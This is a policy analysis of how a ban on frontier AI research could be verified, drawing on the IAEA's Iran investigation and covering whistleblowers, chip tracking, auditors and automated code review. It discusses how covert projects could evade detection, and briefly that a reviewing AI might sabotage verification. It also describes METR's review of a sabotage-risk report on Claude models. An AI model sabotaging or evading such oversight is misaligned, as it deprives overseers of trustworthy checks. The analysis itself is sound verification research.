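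Inspectors asked for access to the building at Parchin in February 2012. Over the following years, satellite images showed Iran altering its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground around them. When the head of the IAEA entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was gone. Samples discredited Iran's explanation that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, because they contained neither explosive compounds nor their precursors. But the samples didn't establish the accusation either. They contained two particles of apparently processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to indicate that nuclear material had been used there.

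### The finding and how late it came

The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that, before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive. Some activities took place after 2003, but "they were not part of a coordinated effort".

"Suitable for" is cautious because it describes only what the structure could do. In its overall assessment, the agency went further and judged that Iran had conducted the earlier activities as a coordinated effort. It added that the activities had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. It had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009.

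US intelligence had reached a similar view in a 2007 estimate, which judged with high confidence that Iran had halted an organised weapons programme in the autumn of 2003 (Davenport, 2015, *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4*). But if the United States was among the states that gave the IAEA information, the two assessments may rest partly on the same evidence.

The formal finding came 12 years after the coordinated work stopped and 26 years after Iran founded the Physics Research Centre. Inspectors knew of the main documents within about two years of the halt order. They took six more years to publish a detailed case and another four to reach a final assessment. Iran caused much of the delay by not engaging substantively with the agency on the weapons questions between August 2008 and the November 2011 report.

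### The archive and the undeclared sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents removed a large collection of records from a warehouse in Tehran. That April, Prime Minister Netanyahu presented the records as the archive of Iran's weapons programme and said they included 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files. Iran called the records a fabrication. The IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 finding and said that it evaluates all relevant information but doesn't discuss it publicly.

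In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran new questions about undeclared material and activities. Inspectors visited Turquzabad that year and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found uranium particles produced by human activity at all three sites (IAEA, 2025). They had been unable to take useful samples at Lavisan-Shian in June 2004 because Iran had thoroughly cleared the site by early that year, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

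In May 2025 the agency brought together its evidence on the four sites. It concluded that three of them had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright and colleagues identify the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. Iran stored leftover material or equipment at the fourth site, Turquzabad, between 2009 and 2018.

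Some of the new evidence linked the sites as parts of an organisation. The Physics Research Centre had set up the pilot uranium plant at Varamin in 1997, which the IAEA called an "organizational link" to Lavisan-Shian. Developers at Lavisan-Shian had made a housing for neutron detectors, and an identical one appeared in an explosive test at Marivan. When staff closed the Varamin plant, they sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and whether they considered it essential. They classed five of the 13 shipping containers they filled as essential, which suggests that somebody wanted to keep the option of resuming the work.

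These discoveries support the 2015 finding that an organisation existed, but they suggest the agency underestimated its progress. In 2015 the IAEA considered that the amount of any nuclear material available to the AMAD Plan would have been within the uncertainties of accounting and measurement. Ten years later it concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb (Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* quotes the passage). It also assessed that Iran had tested full-scale hemispherical implosion systems four times that year. Albright's institute had already judged in 2015 that Iran's weapons work was probably far more extensive than the agency had described (The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* includes this reaction).

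The IAEA acknowledged that it had less information about the organisation after 2003. In 2011 it relayed information from member states that Fakhrizadeh had kept the leading role in a series of successors. The first was SADAT, a defence research section with at least seven centres. Its work was openly military and conventional, but had some possible nuclear applications. By 2011 he was running another defence research body, SPND. Albright and colleagues argue that the weapons effort continued on a smaller scale and was better hidden, and that the word "structured" obscures this. Their main example is the enrichment plant at Fordow, which they say began under the AMAD Plan as a source of weapon-grade uranium and continued in secret. If they are right, Iran made its organisation harder to recognise by spreading it across bodies that also did legitimate work.

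Iran rejected the new assessment within days. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it complained that the findings about the sites came entirely from Israeli documents and that the photographs were of doubtful authenticity. It said Varamin had been used to extract sodium sulphate, and that sabotage was the likely cause of the uranium particles there and at Turquzabad. It also objected that the IAEA's governing board had closed the matter in 2015.

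The IAEA's board closed its consideration of the issue so that the 2015 nuclear deal could proceed, which does not settle the facts. Iran's complaint about the documents also weakens its own case. If Israeli documents led inspectors to the sites, the documents correctly identified places that contained undeclared uranium. Forged documents could have done so only if somebody had also planted the uranium, and Iran had not yet given the agency full evidence of sabotage. The IAEA did not consider Iran's explanations technically credible, and on 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to the summary of the resolution in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That finding concerned undeclared material and Iran's failure to cooperate. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) notes that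 the agency had found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the IAEA's work on Iran did not require measuring radiation. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She attributes the system's success to cross-checking what a state declares against what inspectors collect and information from elsewhere, such as publications and other states. Inspectors could check an AI company's declared projects against its hiring, purchases, travel and research papers in the same way. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of such material, because they would not need anyone's permission.

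Inspectors could also trace an AI organisation by following its people. Iran's organisations changed their names and addresses, but the IAEA could trace Fakhrizadeh from one to the next. An AI inspectorate would have reason to ask about a senior researcher who moves to an obscure institute with several former colleagues. However, tracking people can endanger them. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Researchers may reasonably object to inspectors keeping lists of who matters most, especially as inspectorates cannot always protect their own files. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

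A treaty on AI could copy modified Code 3.1 and require developers to report certain decisions when they make them. MIRI's draft requires this for mid-sized training runs. A similar duty for research projects near the limit of a ban would give inspectors a list of approvals to compare with staff assignments and budgets. Developers could still lie, as Iran did about its facilities, but an unreported project would be a violation even if its purpose was still disputed.

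Environmental sampling does not carry over to AI, because research on a training method leaves no residue comparable to uranium particles. Such particles survived at Varamin for some 16 years after Iran had decommissioned the plant, and they showed that undeclared nuclear material had been there even though the staff and equipment had gone. Once AI researchers have deleted their files and taken the computers away, an inspector who arrives years later may find only an empty office.

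Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Krawec suggests that data centres could submit confidential hardware inventories, much as nuclear facilities list their material, but she considers this hard to achieve soon because a central authority would have to compel it. Inspectors could use an inventory to identify missing or undeclared chips, but not to learn what the declared chips had computed or to detect research on clusters too small to declare.

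The inspectors also had time because Iran lacked weapon-grade uranium. Albright and colleagues call producing it the programme's major bottleneck, so Iran could have had the whole organisation and still been years from a bomb. An AI developer that already owns a large cluster has no such bottleneck and may finish a prohibited training run within months of approving it. A finding made 12 years afterwards could still support a penalty, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

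An AI inspectorate also could not rely on the IAEA's argument that a large, complex set of documents is unlikely to be a forgery. In 2005, skilled people would have needed a long time to invent a thousand pages of consistent technical correspondence, but language models can now produce that volume quickly and cheaply. An inspectorate that received leaked project files from a rival state would therefore have to depend more on what its own staff could check, such as whether the named engineers exist, where they worked, and whether the chips described in the files were in use on the dates given.

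## What can be seen without the developer's cooperation

To catch a covert project while it is still running, a verifier has to use evidence that the project's members fail to hide, because it can't demand their staff lists or computing records. Scher lists eight mechanisms for this situation and ranks them informally, weighing how well each might work against drawbacks such as lost privacy. The mechanisms differ a good deal in whether they would expose teams, tools or approvals, though he does not sort them this way.

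| Mechanism, in Scher's order | What it involves | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Insiders report through secure channels, ideally for a reward | Teams, tools and approvals, as far as the insider knows them |
| Intelligence on known high-risk targets | Agencies watch likely organisations and people | Teams, tools and approvals |
| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Agencies search for organisations and people likely to break the ban | Mostly teams and large purchases |
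| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Teams and approvals |
| International search warrants and inspections | Inspectors examine buildings, files and computers | Teams, tools and approvals, if the records still exist |
| Leadership emphasis on compliance | National leaders declare that taking part is a serious offence, even under orders | Nothing directly, but it may encourage insiders to report |
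| Polygraphs and lie detection | Examiners test what researchers and officials say | Possible lies about teams and approvals |
| Sting operations | Investigators pose as a covert project that needs researchers or chips | Willing recruits and suppliers |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and he regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Engineers there could test new methods and run AI systems that do research, with no inspector monitoring the chips. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, so a verifier that can't find them has to look for people instead.

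### Recruitment and publications

Job advertisements for a new project can show what skills the employer wants, where the work is and roughly how many people it needs. If a shipping company advertised for engineers with experience of training large models, an analyst would have reason to investigate. However, managers of a covert project would probably recruit through acquaintances or transfer people they already employ, so the absence of advertisements is very weak evidence that no project exists.

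Staff movements are harder to disguise. Many of the relevant researchers have public profiles, regular co-authors and a record of conference talks. An analyst could notice that six specialists in the same technique had left their employers within a few months and listed no new ones. This might reveal a team, but not what equipment it had or who had approved the work.

People have also inferred secret work from researchers who stopped publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium, and found that American and British physicists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. Flyorov was right, but he could not tell from the lack of papers who was doing the work or how far they had got, which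 Soviet intelligence learned from spies.

This method would be less reliable for AI. The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and most researchers would stop publishing to comply with a ban. If effort on frontier research fell as steeply as Scher guesses, thousands of people would change jobs at about the same time, and an analyst would have to find out where they had all gone to identify the few who had joined a covert project.

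Open sources are better for catching people who do not hide. Scher expects that some researchers might defy a ban on principle, publish their results online or organise events.

A state that wants secrecy can keep a model unreleased, so outsiders have no product to examine and cannot infer from a release that a team built it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possibilities for what might happen when a Chinese developer builds a model as capable as Claude Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of its power.

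### Chip purchases, rentals and payments

US export controls have given outsiders several years of practice in tracking AI chips. The controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, adds up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and reaches a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing. Epoch estimates that the true total was 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

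Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It scaled up the known cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers to account for undiscovered ones, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but they rest partly on the same press reports, and both depend on assumptions about how much smuggling is discovered. For the first estimate, Epoch assumed 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The study therefore shows that outsiders missed a lot of smuggling, but it can't establish what share they caught.

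Some of the cases suggest that a verifier could compare the hardware a company acquires with what it can house or what is found at its sites. US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. According to the indictment, that company did not have the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. Press reports describe a cloud provider that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the provider's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations Epoch counted.

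Smugglers were also easier to find than a covert project would be. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. A state building a secret cluster would have no reason to advertise. But one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments, so a buyer who at first escaped detection might still be exposed later.

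OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips. They did this only where they already suspected diversion, so the method can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to reveal diversion that nobody suspected.

Ownership records can set a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster would therefore have at most about a million chips, and probably far fewer, because one violator is unlikely to hold every missing chip. But ownership records do not show where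 a chip is or what it is computing.

None of this evidence reveals a team. Even a confirmed delivery of 10,000 chips shows only general computing capacity until someone links it to a prohibited project.

Financial records can help make that link. Scher suggests that states use financial intelligence to detect hiring and the rental of AI chips. A project that rents chips in someone else's data centre receives no shipment for customs officers to trace, but it still has to pay for them. Epoch's estimate leaves out such rentals because US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries. Payroll transfers could identify members of a team, and a budget line could show that someone approved the work. A foreign verifier would see such records only if the money passed through a bank that was willing or obliged to share them. It would be unlikely to see the records of a ministry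 that paid its own staff from a secret budget.

### Electricity and buildings

Large clusters use enough electricity to attract attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It also cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for some 7,700 H100s. Analysts could check that many sites one by one, comparing satellite images with electricity data and the owners' stated purposes.

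At the same rate of consumption, 1,000 H100s need about 1.3 megawatts. Eight need about 10 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply, and would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Verifiers could therefore use power data to detect a frontier training run, but they would probably not detect the research that made it possible.

A state has more ways to hide a data centre than a company does. Some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers substantial covert power generation possible. A state could also build underground. Methods for detecting underground construction may find the site but can't always identify it as a data centre.

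*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could completely rule one out. Its estimates for finding facilities depend partly on whether the verifier works alone, can fly over the territory or gets help from electricity companies. Allowing that help would be a large concession by a cheating state, because its electricity companies would answer to the government running the project.

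Baker and colleagues studied rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. They treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to their six main layers of verification. This seems right, because an image can show a building and its cooling equipment but not who works there or what they are allowed to do. At Parchin in Iran, inspectors had satellite images in 2005 and still chose the wrong buildings to visit.

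### Intercepts, informants and interviews

Intelligence agencies can look for evidence that can't be seen from outside a building. They might intercept messages or break into a network and find a list of engineers, a copy of the training code, or the order that started the project. Approvals are especially hard to discover any other way, because officials can record them in only a few documents.

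Arms control treaties offer some protection for this kind of spying. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed each side to use national technical means for verification and forbade interference with the other's. An AI agreement could include the same rule. That rule would probably protect satellites better than computer intrusion, since no government is likely to agree to leave its networks open.

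Many AI facilities are not currently well protected. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that rivals could steal or spy on models in leading data centres, including the most advanced American ones under construction. The same weaknesses might let a foreign agency see whether a developer was breaking a ban. A secret state project would be a harder target, because its managers would know that foreign agencies were looking for it.

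A state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's permission, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage. Their main reservations are that intelligence gathering is more adversarial than other methods and hard for third parties to check. An intercepted order might convince the agency that obtained it, but the agency may refuse to show the order to an international council because doing so would reveal how it got access. The accused state could then call the order a forgery, as Iran did with the documents about its missile warhead.

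AI may make this problem worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available, but will also produce vast amounts of disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important. These sources may also be in more danger, because counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate.

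Interviews are a more open way to learn from people. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Inspectors can compare several people's accounts, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies may reveal a violation. This depends on how well the participants lie, so it is unclear how often it would work. Scher proposes that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would protect an honest researcher, but if the same government ran the covert project, its representative would be present while the researcher decided whether to talk.

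Better lie detection would make interviews much more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Suppose a test flagged 80% of liars and 10% of honest people, and inspectors gave it to 30,000 researchers, 50 of whom belonged to a covert project. It would flag 40 members of the project and 2,995 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide whom to investigate further. With this many false positives, though, they would need a second source to narrow the list. Baker and colleagues also warn that states could abuse better lie detectors.

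Once a verifier has an address, it can ask for a search. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants to search buildings and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in any member state, which the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, so nobody knows whether a state would admit inspectors to a secret site. A search also needs a lead, which in many cases would be a report from an insider.

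### Designing a whistleblower programme

An insider can explain what the work is for, which satellite images and purchase records rarely reveal. Soviet defectors provided this kind of information about their country's biological weapons programme. An engineer might know the names of the team, the purpose of its code and what the managers said about the ban. However, managers can divide the work so that most people see only a small part of it, and a technician who maintains the chips may not know that the training run is illegal.

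People are more likely to report a violation if they know what counts as one and whom to tell. Scher recommends secure reporting channels, including anonymous ones, and training researchers on the rules and how to report breaches. Baker and colleagues describe reporting programmes that are narrow in scope and non-public. Under that design, an employee could tell the verifier about a prohibited training run without publishing the company's code. Governments would also find such a programme easier to accept, because they would have less reason to fear that it would permit foreign spying in general.

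Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as a model for rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. It also allows anonymous reports and protects whistleblowers from retaliation. If an AI regulator used the same percentages and collected a $35 million fine, the whistleblower would receive between $3.5 million and $10.5 million. That is a lot of money for most employees, but a senior researcher with a large shareholding could lose more by exposing the company.

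The SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of a fine because it has power over the companies it punishes. An international inspectorate that exposed a secret state project might collect nothing, so it would need a separate reward fund. It would also have to pay sooner, because a person who informs on a military project may have to leave the country within days, while a financial whistleblower can sometimes keep an ordinary job during a case that lasts years.

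For this reason, asylum may matter more than money. Scher suggests that governments also guarantee asylum to the whistleblower's family, since a state could otherwise punish relatives who stayed behind. A guarantee would only help people who could leave the country. If a government kept the families of its most important researchers under watch, an anonymous channel might be the only safe option, but the verifier would then find it harder to question the informant or judge whether the report was true.

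Leaders can encourage reporting by declaring that orders from above do not excuse a violation. As a precedent, Scher cites James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. Their replies ran to nearly 700 pages. But the reports went to the CIA's own management, and the public learned of the abuses mainly from journalists and later investigations. A leader who had secretly approved an AI project could make a similar declaration publicly and tell the project's staff to ignore it.

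Whistleblower programmes and the other "personnel-based" verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe need little new technology, so governments could start them soon. The remaining layers need new security features in chips, or devices that monitor the chips, and engineers could probably bypass these until the technology improves.

### How often people reveal a secret

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a model of how long conspiracies can last before someone inside exposes them, deliberately or by accident. The chance of exposure by year *t* is

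1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year. The chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret that year. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of exposure.

He estimated *p* at about 4 in a million. A project of 100 people would then have about a 0.04% chance of exposure each year and a 0.2% chance over five years. The five-year chance rises to 2% for 1,000 people and 43% for 30,000. If these figures applied to AI, a verifier could expect almost nothing from spontaneous leaks unless the project was enormous. His estimate is 2,500 times smaller than the 1% used earlier to illustrate how team size affects risk. At 1%, a project of 100 people would almost certainly be exposed within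 five years.

The main criticism of the model is that Grimes fitted *p* to conspiracies that had been exposed, including the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. His sample could not include conspiracies that stayed secret. If there were many of them, the true risk per person is lower than his estimate, and the model overstates the chance of exposure.

The risk could also be higher for a covert AI project. The people in Grimes's cases had no inspectorate offering them money, asylum and a confidential channel, and some may have believed their actions were legal. Grimes also counted only public exposure, whereas a verifier needs just one person to talk in private.

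Solving the formula for *p* shows how much a whistleblower programme would have to achieve. For a project of 100 people to have an even chance of exposure within five years, *p* would need to be about 0.15%, or roughly 370 times Grimes's estimate. For a project of 1,000, it would need to be about 37 times his estimate. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers might raise *p* that far, but no one has tested them on a secret AI project.

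### How much computing a state could divert

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt to estimate what a state could hide. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this "Plan A", the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could audit.

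Plan A's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing that China could secretly acquire by the start of the deal. Readers quote the supplement in the discussion below AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, and they give the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It covers what China could take "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", so American analysts might have strong suspicions well before China reached the limit. According to a reply in the same discussion, the 1.5 million figure does not yet account for detection, so it is not an estimate of what China could keep hidden for years.

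Running so many chips secretly would be harder than acquiring them. At the H100's power consumption, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need almost two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more computing for the same electricity, so the actual demand would be lower. The installation would still be much larger than one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which *How to Catch a GPU* describes as difficult to conceal.

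The smuggling figures are a reason to doubt the lower half of the range. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers moved about 3% of the world's AI computing to China while the United States was trying to stop them, which is more than twice the upper end of the Plan A estimate. The comparison is imperfect, because the smugglers had at least two years and left enough evidence for indictments. Plan A would also give American auditors access to chip factories and records, which they lack now. But the comparison suggests that the Plan A estimate depends heavily on the assumption of competent enforcement.

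Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the forecasters accept some undetected cheating. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the plan, so his account is not independent. He reports that they expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a military project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On this view, the verifier only has to find enough chips to keep a covert project slow.

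That conclusion depends on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, the rapid stage of AI progress would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1% of the computing power would take 36 times as long, with a range of about 12 to 64 times. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and it remains substantially uncertain. It would like more research on whether governments could soon take steps to make such projects much less viable.

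One reader also asked what would stop a covert project from reinventing the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. The plan would hold back progress on algorithms and let legal developers improve their models mainly by adding computing power, which a covert project can't easily copy. This leaves the plan vulnerable if someone discovers a much more efficient method. Alexander concedes that once people can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, neither country could be sure that the other was complying.

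In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so it is not worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from the deal slowing the United States, even if its own secret project failed. The reader did not consider that getting caught and slowing its own legal developers would hurt China. Still, a government might start a covert project in case the deal collapsed, without expecting to win, so a low chance of success is weak evidence that nobody will try.

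A commenter on *AI 2040* described a situation in which finding chips would hardly help. Another participant had proposed keeping advanced AI research secret from the public, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Under that arrangement, both governments might learn of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, and each could run it without the other noticing. The project would not need a large purchase of chips or a conspicuous power supply. The other government could expect to find out only if an intelligence service intercepted the decision to use the algorithm or one of the few people who knew about it was willing to talk.

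## What auditors inside a developer can see

Auditors can ask a declared developer for staff lists and budgets that a foreign intelligence service would have to steal, because the developer has agreed to let the verifier in. However, the developer usually decides which projects the auditors hear about. They could examine every project on the developer's list, find all of them lawful, and still not know about a dozen engineers working on a prohibited capability on another floor.

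Scher lists ways to monitor declared developers. Two of them cover chip design and manufacturing, and matter only if the treaty restricts research on better chips. He ranks the methods informally, as he does for covert projects, and puts automated code review first and resident auditors second.

### Resident auditors and interviews

A resident auditor works full time at the developer's site. Scher cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI company, a resident could notice engineers who never attend the meetings of their official project, or a locked room assigned to nobody on the floor plan. Residents are therefore most useful for finding teams. They would learn about approvals only if they could attend the meetings where managers allocate money and computing time, and they would need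 to read code to recognise a specialised tool.

The developer can get round resident auditors by moving the work. Unlike reactor operators, who have to be near the reactor, AI researchers can work from any building with a network connection, including a contractor's. Scher suggests that inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. If that proved too easy to evade, researchers could work in secured rooms without their own phones or laptops. Employers already compare network activity and badge records to catch people who secretly hold a second job. A covert project is harder to catch this way, because managers may be involved and can hand out laptops without the monitoring software.

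What auditors learn from interviews depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has a covert team of 12, and auditors choose 15 employees at random to interview. They have about a 9% chance of meeting at least one member of the team. For a team of 40, the chance is about 26%. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one of the 12, they would need to interview about 440 people, and any team member they met might still lie.

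Auditors would do better to start with people who serve many projects, such as administrators who open accounts, finance staff who pay invoices, and recruiters. The 12 engineers can avoid most of their colleagues, but somebody has to give them access to a computing cluster. An administrator may not know what the engineers are doing but can still tell an auditor that they are a group. The developer can reduce the risk of exposure by letting the team run its own systems, but this takes more people and equipment.

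### Records and registered research plans

A treaty could also make developers keep records of meetings, code changes and computing work, and hand over those the auditors select. Scher considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors, and probably more acceptable to companies, but weaker as evidence. Records are a good place to look for approvals, but auditors have to know what to ask for. If they request every document about training spread across scattered sites, the developer does the search and can overlook a project with an innocent-sounding name.

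Auditors can more safely request complete lists that departments keep for their own purposes. If the payroll has 2,000 names and the project lists account for 1,988, the auditor has 12 people to ask about. In a real company, most of the unexplained names would belong to new recruits, people on leave and staff left off because a manager forgot to update a spreadsheet. A careful violator would give each member of the covert team a cover assignment on an official project, so that the totals matched. Auditors would then have to ask the other members of those projects whether they had worked with the person.

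Scher also mentions a ledger of the developer's code with cryptographic signatures, so that auditors could detect later changes. The ledger protects auditors against a developer that rewrites its records after a complaint, but it doesn't help if the covert team keeps its code elsewhere from the start.

Under advance registration, researchers submit their plans before they begin, and the verifier checks the plans against the ban. Medical researchers already register clinical trials, though Scher thinks an automated check could be much faster. He sees the main benefit as preventing accidental breaches. Registration may also leave violators with fewer excuses, because a prohibited project could go ahead only if reviewers had misjudged its plan or somebody had evaded registration. But research results are hard to predict, so researchers could submit an honest plan, pass the check, and still end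 up doing prohibited work later.

A covert team would either not register its project or register it as something else. Engineers developing scattered-site training might say they were making training more tolerant of network failures, which is a real problem even inside a single data centre. Auditors could compare the register with staff and budgets, but someone would still have to notice what work was missing from it. Scher's related proposal, a review of research results before publication, is even less likely to expose a covert team, because the team would have no reason to publish.

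### Signed attestations

Attestations are one of the cheapest mechanisms to introduce. Every so often, five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that no prohibited research was under way or planned. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States personally certify financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements.

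Scher concedes that attestations would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. If management picks five signatories who have never heard of the covert project, all of them can sign in good faith. Even if auditors picked the five at random, the chance that at least one of them would be among the 12 team members is about 3%.

The statement would be stronger evidence if it came from the heads of finance, security and computing. These people would either know about the project or have failed to look, and criminal penalties would give them a reason to look. A signed attestation also helps an employee who later decides to talk, because it records what the company denied and who denied it.

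### Automated code review

For code review, the developer would run all its production and research code through an AI system that looks for signs of prohibited work. Scher would consider extending this to experiment logs and research documents. The system might report only what bears on compliance, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors never see the rest. Companies would find this easier to accept than an outsider who reads everything. Code review is aimed mainly at tools, though the names attached to a flagged file could also lead auditors to a team.

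A reviewer that often misses prohibited code could still be useful. Suppose it had only a 1% chance of flagging each change a covert team made. If the chances were independent, it would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the team's first 300 changes. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a disguise that worked once would probably work again. Scher worries that developers could manipulate the reviewing AI, that it might not be good enough at the job, and that it might try to sabotage verification.

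The bigger problem is making sure that the system reviews all the code. Scher acknowledges that outside inspectors would struggle to verify that every required review takes place. If a covert team kept its code in its own repository, even a very capable system would never review it. Auditors would again have to find the repository first, through an access list, a network record or a person.

### METR's early reviews

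No inspectorate has yet used these methods to enforce a ban on AI research. The closest practice is that of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has reviewed companies' claims about the risks of their own models. In its first evaluations, METR tested some models before release, and companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits, but it had no formal agreements guaranteeing access, according to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

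METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of such a process. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. From 20 August 2025, a small team at METR read the unredacted argument and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and questioned staff in a shared Slack channel.

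METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or reject. One was that METR knew of every surprising innovation that would substantially affect the model's relevant abilities. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, and asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic appealed for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

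Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, but a cooperative company had still given an unreliable answer about its own work, which is a reason to doubt signed statements that nobody follows up.

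METR's procedure would have been unlikely to find hidden staff, which was not its purpose. The checklist concerned a model that METR already knew about, and people on a secret project would not have answered an appeal for volunteers. But showing the answers to employees would be useful under a ban. If the checklist included a statement that the company had no project on scattered-site training, everyone who knew of such a project would learn that their employer was lying to the auditors. The company would then have to trust more people to stay silent.

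### Four companies at once

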